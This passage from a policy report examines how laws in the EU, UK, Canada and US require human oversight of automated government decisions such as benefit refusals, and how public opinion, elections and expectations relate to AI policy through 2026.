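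Appeals have a weakness too, because they depend on the claimant to act. In the 2015 Robodebt pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. An appeal may also correct one case and leave the rule in place. The inquiry's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), lists the tribunal that heard welfare appeals among the institutions that failed to hinder the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings, and wanted such rulings published.

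### Designs that help

Some experiments have improved decisions by making people reach a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's advice. This takes time, which may be why agencies that buy software to clear a backlog have been slow to adopt it. It would take less time to have officials decide a random sample of claims without ever seeing the recommendation. This would maintain their skills, which is also why Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand for part of each shift. Reviewing the cases where the officials and the system disagreed would also show how often each was wrong.

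The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their choices had worked out. Gaudeul and colleagues add that somebody should review the overrides for bias. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to listen to frontline staff and to publish their rules so that outside experts could examine them. It also suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Such a body could compare decisions across files, which a caseworker can't do.

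Green would go further and require a written justification, then public approval, before an agency adopts an algorithm. The justification would have to include evidence that the planned oversight works. Walter (2023) similarly wants human overseers only where they have proved effective for the task. That is a sensible standard, although an agency may need a limited trial to produce the evidence.

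Agencies can also give reviewers fewer cases. In the invented example, 25 reviewers who check 1,000 claims a day have ten minutes for each and catch half the errors. If a fifth of the claims are refusals and only those need approval, each reviewer has eight a day and 50 minutes for each, enough to catch five in six wrongful refusals. But no one then checks the awards, so the agency has to decide how much public money it will risk on wrongful awards to avoid refusing people who qualify.

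## Which levels of oversight does the law require?

Rules in Europe, Canada and the United States limit which decisions, including refusals, an agency may leave to a machine. The limits mostly depend on how much a decision affects someone rather than on how capable the machine is. Few rules require a person to approve every decision. More often, a system may act by itself as long as the person affected can reach a human afterwards.

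### The European ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the company involved, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treated this right as a "prohibition in principle", which an organisation can break even if nobody complains.

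An organisation may still automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Public agencies will usually need legal authorisation, because a claimant has no contract with a benefits office and can hardly consent freely if refusing means receiving no money.

A parliament can therefore authorise fully automated decisions, but it must give people a right to human intervention. The text of Article 22 guarantees that right only when the organisation relies on a contract or on consent. But the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must also give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their view and to challenge the decision.

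On the ten-level scale, Article 22 normally requires level 5 or below, where nothing takes effect without a person. If a law authorises it, an agency can go up to about level 7, where the computer acts first and a person can correct the result later. Level 6 is harder to place because a supervisor can have a veto but never look at the case, and a refusal that goes out when the time for a veto ends still seems to rest solely on automated processing.

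The rule is stricter for sensitive data, such as health data. The warehouse worker's claim for disability benefit depends on medical reports, so the stricter rule applies. Unless the worker gave explicit consent, a law that let software decide the claim would also need to serve a substantial public interest and be proportionate to its aim.

### When a score counts as the decision

The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by using software only for advice. In that case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

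The judges disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. They also relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

They also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank would have to explain a score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

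The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that buys fraud scores from a company and stops payments to nearly everyone with a high score. Calling the score advisory wouldn't change this if officials almost always followed it. Good advice is therefore more likely than bad advice to count as a decision, because officials have more reason to follow it.

The judgment doesn't specify how often officials must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. Advice that people often reject, as the professionals did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, is far from deciding almost all cases. The SCHUFA case also involved two separate companies, whereas an agency that scores its own claimants can explain both the score and the refusal. The judges' argument about a gap is therefore weaker for such an agency, although their broad reading of "decision" still applies.

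A caseworker's signature may not be enough either. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on what makes human intervention meaningful under Article 22. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority expects human assessors to consider all the relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, which a caseworker who sees only the score can't do.

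The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. A draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights campaigners. EDRi welcomed the move.

### Override and stop under the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR deals with who makes a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers people's ability to control high-risk systems that make or support decisions, including those that assess job applicants, borrowers and people claiming public benefits.

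The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" it. They also need a "stop" button or something similar that brings the system to a safe halt. Johnson and colleagues found that the original table of ten levels left out stopping.

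None of this requires a person to approve each decision. A system could comply if it sends out decisions while a supervisor watches, ready to stop or reverse them. The minimum is therefore a human on the loop, around level 6 or 7. The same system could still break Article 22 if no law authorised it, so an agency has to check that article too.

Article 14 requires companies to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system makes recommendations. This requirement is modest, because people can know about a bias and still have it, and a similar warning had little effect in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

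The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. It in effect requires two humans in the loop, because nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

However, EU or national law can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. Governments are most likely to want such systems in these areas. The other duties in Article 14 still apply there.

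### The delay and the exemption for existing systems

As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit and justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries' slowness in setting up supervisory authorities.

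Systems already on the market before those dates are also exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a particular type and model went on the market. If a company sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting the new requirements.

Public authorities that use high-risk systems intended for them, and the companies that supply those systems, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. A benefits agency could therefore use an older claims system for more than two and a half years after the main rules start without meeting them, whereas a private employer might be able to do so indefinitely with an older hiring system.

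Critics expect companies to exploit this exemption. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who called it "a loophole" and warned that it rewards companies for releasing risky systems early. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that hiring software, for example, could stay outside the rules permanently.

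The exemption may not last long for systems built on recent AI models. A vendor that wants to keep up will probably replace the model, which could well count as a significant change. Older scoring formulas are more likely to benefit, because they can run for years without a redesign. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, regardless of when the system went on the market.

The European Parliament and Council made two other changes that affect oversight. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The other change allows organisations that use high-risk AI to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could make it easier for auditors to find discrimination.

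### The United Kingdom reverses the default

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it. DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026) reports that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. For most personal data, an organisation no longer needs a contract, consent or a specific law to automate a significant decision.

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, people must still receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The EU prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, while the UK now permits most of them if a person is available afterwards. In practice, this moves the default from about level 5 to about level 7.

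Sensitive data is the main exception. A significant decision that uses health data still can't be fully automated unless the person gives explicit consent, or the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either required or authorised by law or necessary for a contract. The disability claim would therefore get much the same protection as in the EU, but an application for a parking permit that depends only on the applicant's address would not.

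A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This should rule out relying on an official who clicks "approve" without thinking, but the Act doesn't define "meaningful". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. With Parliament's approval, a minister can also make regulations that treat particular kinds of case as having or lacking meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping, or to count a fairly minimal review as meaningful.

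The police can do without the usual safeguards for automated decisions where this is necessary for reasons such as preventing crime or protecting national security. A suspect might then never learn about the decision, but the police must still reconsider it as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

The test is weaker still for the intelligence services. The limits on automated decisions apply to them only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so a veto that nobody uses seems to be enough to avoid the limits. At a benefits office, by contrast, a supervisor who could have stepped in but never looked at the case would probably not count as meaningful human involvement.

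### Canada ties human involvement to impact

Canada comes closest to writing a scale of oversight into its rules. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must assess a system's likely impact before using it and publish the results. The assessment assigns the system one of four levels, which determines what a person has to do.

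| Impact level | Typical effects | Human involvement | Who approves the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None required for each decision | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | None required for each decision | No special approval |
| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
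| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At levels III and IV, the directive also requires specific points at which people can intervene before the final decision. A system that refuses disability benefits would probably belong at level III, because a refusal can leave someone without an income for months. The approvals in the last column address Green's concern that oversight can shift blame onto junior staff. When a deputy head has to approve the system, a senior official is answerable for choosing it.

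The directive also covers systems that only help an official. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts software that summarises a client's file, calculates a score or recommends a decision, even when an officer has the final say. The directive isn't limited to AI. It would probably have covered a scheme like Robodebt, because the scheme's averaging replaced an official's judgement and no law prescribed that averaging. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act would probably not have applied, because it covers only AI.

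The directive has some large gaps. It excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces and national security systems, although the guide encourages departments to follow it as far as they can in national security work. It also excludes software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Because the directive is an instruction to departments rather than a statute, they can apply to an internal board for exceptions.

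The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes requiring departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and every time a person overrides the system, then use those records to correct problems. This would be an improvement because departments could check whether their reviewers help.

### American rules for agencies and businesses

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements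 for a particular use.

The memorandum leaves each agency to decide what level of oversight is suitable, so a person might approve every decision, watch the system or review complaints. A claimant would find the memorandum harder to rely on than a statute, because it is an instruction from the White House to agencies.

Some states regulate private companies more closely. Mondaq's *Automated decision making under the microscope* describes California rules that let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions, find out how a system works, and appeal to a human. The right to opt out has several exceptions, but unlike the other rules, it lets people avoid an automated decision instead of contesting it later. The California rules bind businesses, so they don't help someone whose claim a state agency has refused.

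### Human judgement and autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Commanders can use weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, although most such weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

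What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing where and when to switch on a system that shoots down incoming missiles. That one decision would cover many shots, since nobody could approve each one in time. During the attack, the system could be operating at level 7 or above.

China told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that it favoured banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these very narrowly, as weapons that nobody controls at any point during their task and that nobody can stop once they have started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would not cover most autonomous weapons.

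The United States and China have agreed more easily about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. This rules out full AI control of that decision, but it is a political statement with no means of enforcement.

### Does any rule permit or forbid full control?

The next table applies the main civilian rules to two decisions from earlier in the report.

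| Rule | Refusing a disability claim | Refusing a parking permit because of the applicant's address |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person decides, unless the claimant explicitly consents or a law allows automation in the substantial public interest | A person decides, unless a law allows automation |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | The system may decide if people can override and stop it | Probably not covered |
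| UK Act of 2025 | Much the same as under the GDPR | The system may decide, with human intervention on request |
| Canadian directive | A person probably has to decide | The system may decide |

None of these rules bans automated decisions altogether. Canada's requirement that a human make high-impact decisions and the EU's two-person check on biometric matches come closest, but both have exceptions.

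At least outside policing and intelligence, European and British rules on personal data let an AI system make significant decisions alone only if the person affected can bring in a human afterwards. How far this falls short of giving the system full control depends on how quickly the agency deals with requests for a human.

Canada is the most permissive about small decisions. At the two lower impact levels, a department can make a decision without human involvement, but it must still tell people about any way to challenge the result.

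Greater accuracy doesn't exempt a system from any of these civilian rules. Canada won't let a department remove human involvement from a high-impact decision on the grounds that its software makes fewer mistakes than its officials, and Article 22 has no exception for superhuman performance. A parliament that believed a system performed that well could pass a law authorising more automation, but it would still have to provide the safeguards. Most participants in the Global Dialogues took a similar view. Under these rules, reviewers may have to stay even where they add more errors than they remove.

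These rules mainly protect individuals in decisions about their own cases, such as disability claims. They apply much less to an AI that divides a national budget or writes a pension policy. The Canadian guide places systems that support policy decisions outside the directive and only suggests that departments follow it voluntarily. The obstacles to using AI for such decisions would come mostly from constitutional law, as the Albanian court's reasoning about Diella suggests.

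## Do public expectations shape policy, or does policy shape them?

Most people say they want a person to be available when a machine makes a decision, and many of the rules require one, but that doesn't show that public opinion produced the rules. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, years before most people had used a chatbot, so opinions about today's AI can't explain its Article 22 on automated decisions. Governments and parties can also shape public opinion by telling people what to expect of AI.

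### Expectations that help fulfil themselves

A new technology needs money and staff before anyone can show that it works. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises about the future supply much of the momentum during this period and help sustain investment. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, developed this line of research. Its central idea is that expectations make a technology more likely to arrive by attracting money, giving separate organisations a common goal and helping to justify favourable rules.

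Suppose a minister expects AI to halve the time it takes to decide disability claims. The minister pays for a system, the agency makes its old files machine-readable, and parliament changes the law to allow automated awards. If claims are decided faster five years later, that will be partly because the minister expected them to be. A minister who expected AI to be useless would not have paid for the system, so the agency would have had no results that might prove the minister wrong.

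Expectations don't always fulfil themselves. Albania's government promised that Diella would take over public tenders, but a year later Diella had no clear role in them. The theory is also mainly about people who can raise or spend money, such as scientists, companies and ministers. Ordinary voters' expectations affect an agency's budget only if somebody in power takes notice of them.

### Shared pictures in Japan and the United Kingdom

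Countries can react to the same technology in very different ways. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares the history of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that needed "containment" because it might run out of control. In South Korea the dominant picture was "atoms for development", and the state built nuclear technology into its plans for the nation. The two countries then responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and to the anti-nuclear movement.

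Jasanoff and Kim call such pictures "sociotechnical imaginaries". Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling defined them in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy* as imagined forms of social life and social order centred on innovation. An imaginary differs from an average of survey answers because institutions also act on it, for instance in laws and budgets.

Japan seems to be fairly welcoming of AI. Japanese respondents were more open than British ones to AI in parliament, which Pickering and colleagues linked to the country's long acceptance of robots. Japan's AI law has no penalties and relies on social pressure and voluntary compliance, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Both are consistent with a country that sees AI as helpful and trusts companies to behave.

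In Britain, it is harder to tell which shapes the other. The government hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023 but has since made it easier for organisations to automate significant decisions. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 60 per cent of British respondents thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3 per cent thought it was doing too much. In another survey that year, 68 per cent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively.

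This comparison is much less substantial than Jasanoff and Kim's. Japan might have written a law without penalties for reasons unrelated to robots. The similarity between opinion and law in Japan doesn't by itself show which influenced the other, or whether something else influenced both.

### What people ask governments to do

Most Americans want AI kept under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from 24 to 28 September 2026. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times.

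Another September poll, by CBS News, asked 1,277 adults whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 per cent chose safe and responsible development and 23 per cent chose staying ahead. The poll also found that more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

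Many people doubt that the government will do what they want on AI. In a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than preferred either one.

"Human control" is also a vague demand. It could mean that an official approves every refusal of a benefit, that an engineer can switch a system off, or that no AI escapes its makers' control. A government that provided only an off switch could satisfy some of the eight in ten and disappoint others who wanted a person involved in each decision.

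The best international evidence on what people want from regulation is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

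People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This was about four times the effect of either of the proposals' other two features. Safety was more popular in all seven countries, although the difference in China was small enough to be due to chance. For policing, the AI use closest to ordinary government work, people preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms.

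The experiment shows that putting safety first caused people to favour a proposal, but it can't show what caused that preference. People who saw AI as risky cared more about safety, but the experiment didn't vary how risky they thought AI was, so something else could explain both. Left-right ideology made no difference to which proposals people preferred.

### Elections and the midterms of 2026

Voters can turn such preferences into policy by electing people who share them. In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and analysts disagree about how much AI contributed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over AI data centres helped Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI didn't decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

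The polls give each of them some support. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an October survey in which less than 1 per cent of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, the subject ranked tenth out of 11. Yet in exit polls, 55 per cent of voters in Ohio, 57 per cent in Texas and 53 per cent in Mississippi called it a crucial or major factor.

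These answers are compatible, because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues major. Voters who called AI a crucial or major factor were also more likely to choose the Democrat. An exit poll can't show whether AI won the party some of those votes or whether people who were voting Democratic anyway were more worried about AI.

The influence of public opinion on policy is much clearer in local votes on data centres, where the results became policy. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts 41 such measures in ten states, of which 40 went against the industry. Some were outright bans, while others only required approval for new buildings or changed zoning rules. But these votes have little to do with how much authority AI should have in government. Someone may oppose a data centre because it is noisy and could raise electricity bills, and still be happy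 for software to decide parking permits.

Campaign money is harder to interpret. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First, a group that favours stricter regulation, won. Leading the Future, a rival group that wants lighter rules, backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won. Its higher win rate doesn't mean voters preferred lighter rules, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

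The lesson politicians draw from an election may matter more than voters' actual motives. Three weeks before the 2026 midterms, Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the federal communications regulator, predicted that if Sherrod Brown won in Ohio and Governor Greg Abbott lost in Texas, other politicians would conclude that the revolt against AI and data centres was real (Broadband Breakfast, *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI*, 2026). Both happened. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that some members of Congress already see the result as a mandate to act against large technology companies.

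Politicians can also respond to voters before an election. Abbott had welcomed data centres, but in August he froze new connections to the Texas grid. That looks like a concession to public anger, though requests for power had also exceeded five times the grid's record peak, which would have worried him even without an election.

Hashim expects strong legislation on the most powerful AI models to pass early in 2027, but the obstacles are considerable. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) points to the president's veto, the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and disagreements among Democrats. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) adds that the election doesn't cancel any of the administration's existing orders on AI.

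Hearings may affect AI inside government sooner than new laws do. The law firm Jones Walker thinks the new committees are likely to examine how federal agencies decide which of their AI systems are "high-impact", the category that triggers the White House's requirements for human oversight. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask what limits apply to AI in military planning. The campaign focused on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots and gave little attention to either subject, so voters may have changed the oversight of government AI unintentionally.

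### Consultations and citizens' panels

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) argue that public opinion will influence both what AI policy becomes and what it should be, and that studying it gives a voice to people whom AI will affect. They also warn that the results depend on how questions are worded, who is asked and when.

Panels avoid some of these problems by giving their members time to learn about a specific use of AI. But there is little evidence that their conclusions change what agencies do. The study of the Norwegian deliberative poll, for example, measured the poll's effect on participants rather than on any ministry.

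Whoever runs a panel can influence its answer, because people's opinions of AI depend on what they have just learned about it. An agency that has already bought a system and writes the panel's briefing could shape the opinions it then collects. An independent body could write the briefing instead, and the agency could promise in advance to publish its reasons for rejecting any of the panel's recommendations.

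### Backlash against a particular system

Governments find it harder to ignore people a system has harmed. Robodebt ended in refunds and a public inquiry, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal brought down a government. In both cases, harm that had already happened influenced policy more than public expectations did.

A scandal can still change what people expect of later systems. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where public preferences about regulation have been very sensitive to prominent events. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal may have made civil servants there more wary of algorithms.

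Public backlash depends on people noticing what is being done. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes reporting that some of the data centre votes were direct responses to projects already under way. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, placed financial and operational limits on large companies seeking tax breaks. Residents can find out that a company plans to build a data centre nearby, but a claimant can't see that a scoring formula treats one group more harshly than another. Some of the most harmful government systems may therefore provoke no backlash for years.

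### What officials themselves expect

The views of officials who decide whether to buy or restrict AI changed quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats.

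Officials also became more pessimistic about AI over the same year. In 2022, 37 per cent thought its overall effect up to 2100 would be positive and 35 per cent negative. In 2023 the figures were 22 and 55 per cent. ChatGPT is a plausible cause of both the pessimism and the increased support for regulation, but Hatz and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other events. It also isn't clear that officials' pessimism led them to want more regulation, since the two opinions could have shifted together.

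Party differences suggest that expectations explain only part of what officials want. Democratic and Republican officials gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more willing to regulate it. Two officials who expect the same increase in surveillance can disagree about how to respond because they have different views of government.

Officials who know AI better also tend to approve of it more. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 local officials in October 2020 and scored how much they used AI, from 0 to 3 (*What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, 2021). Each extra point was associated with about a quarter of a point more support for self-driving cars on a five-point scale. Officials who said they were familiar with AI were also more likely to approve of uses such as facial recognition and planning for natural disasters.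 Familiarity may reassure people, or people who like technology may both use it and approve of it more.

Both surveys recorded officials' attitudes but did not track what they bought or banned. Many officials had little reason to think hard about AI. In the surveys by Hatz and colleagues, 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to make decisions about it in the next few years, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make them. If officials are this unsure, a persuasive vendor or an angry public meeting could probably change their minds quite easily.

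### When voters follow their parties

Opinion can also follow politics. In late 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Rutgers found that 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By summer 2026, under Donald Trump, confidence had fallen to 44 per cent among Democrats and risen to 56 per cent among Republicans, but had barely changed among adults overall. Better technology or worse accidents alone would probably have moved both parties in the same direction.

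Other polls show that the gap between the parties depends on the question. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a clear gap in views of AI's effect on society, but GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a poll that found almost no gap in how concerned people feel.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
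|---|---|---|---|
| Confident AI will act in the public interest, late 2024 | 56% | 45% | Rutgers |
| The same, summer 2026 | 44% | 56% | Rutgers |
| AI should be strictly regulated | 62% | 57% | Rutgers |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | The Pulse of NH |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | GZERO Media |

The most obvious explanation for the reversal is that people took cues from their party's leaders. Trump has backed fast development and called warnings about AI a hoax. Horowitz and Kahn argue that political leaders influence the public more often than the public influences them, because most people can't follow every issue, so they look to leaders they regard as relevant. They cite climate change, where such cues partly explain why Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether it is real.

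Another possibility is that voters were judging the people in charge of AI. A Democrat who trusted Biden's regulators could reasonably expect less from the same technology under Trump, even without hearing a politician mention it. Expectations follow politics in both explanations, but leaders persuade voters only in the first. Rutgers didn't test either explanation, but an experiment could do so by randomly attaching a Democrat's or a Republican's name to the same plan for using AI in a benefits office.

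The reversal didn't extend to views on regulation. Most Republicans still wanted AI strictly regulated in 2026, even though their president favoured light regulation and they had become more confident in the technology. The local officials, by contrast, agreed across parties about AI's effects but split by party over regulation. Politicians may think about regulation in party terms more than voters do. If so, a president may be able to change what supporters expect of AI fairly quickly without persuading them that it needs less oversight.

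### Policy that goes against public demand

In the United States, federal policy has gone against majority opinion on AI regulation. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 per cent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. But in December, Trump signed an executive order threatening to withhold some federal broadband funds from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

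Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and market-led governance, fits public preferences less well than the Chinese or European approaches, even among Americans. They think the EU's approach comes closest, though the EU has since postponed its main duties on high-risk systems. Public opinion evidently doesn't determine policy by itself in the US or the EU.

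One reason may be that politicians can ignore a widespread demand and still lose few votes. Eight in ten Americans want AI under human control, but hardly any call AI their most important issue, and many trust neither party to deal with it. Companies that want lighter rules care about the subject every day and can pay for campaigns.

Policymakers may also have different priorities from the public. In the seven-country experiment, people with a high income, a high level of education and a managerial or professional job put less weight on safety than everyone else, though they still preferred it to innovation. Legislators and senior officials mostly come from this group. Even without outside pressure, they could therefore write rules less cautious than most people want.
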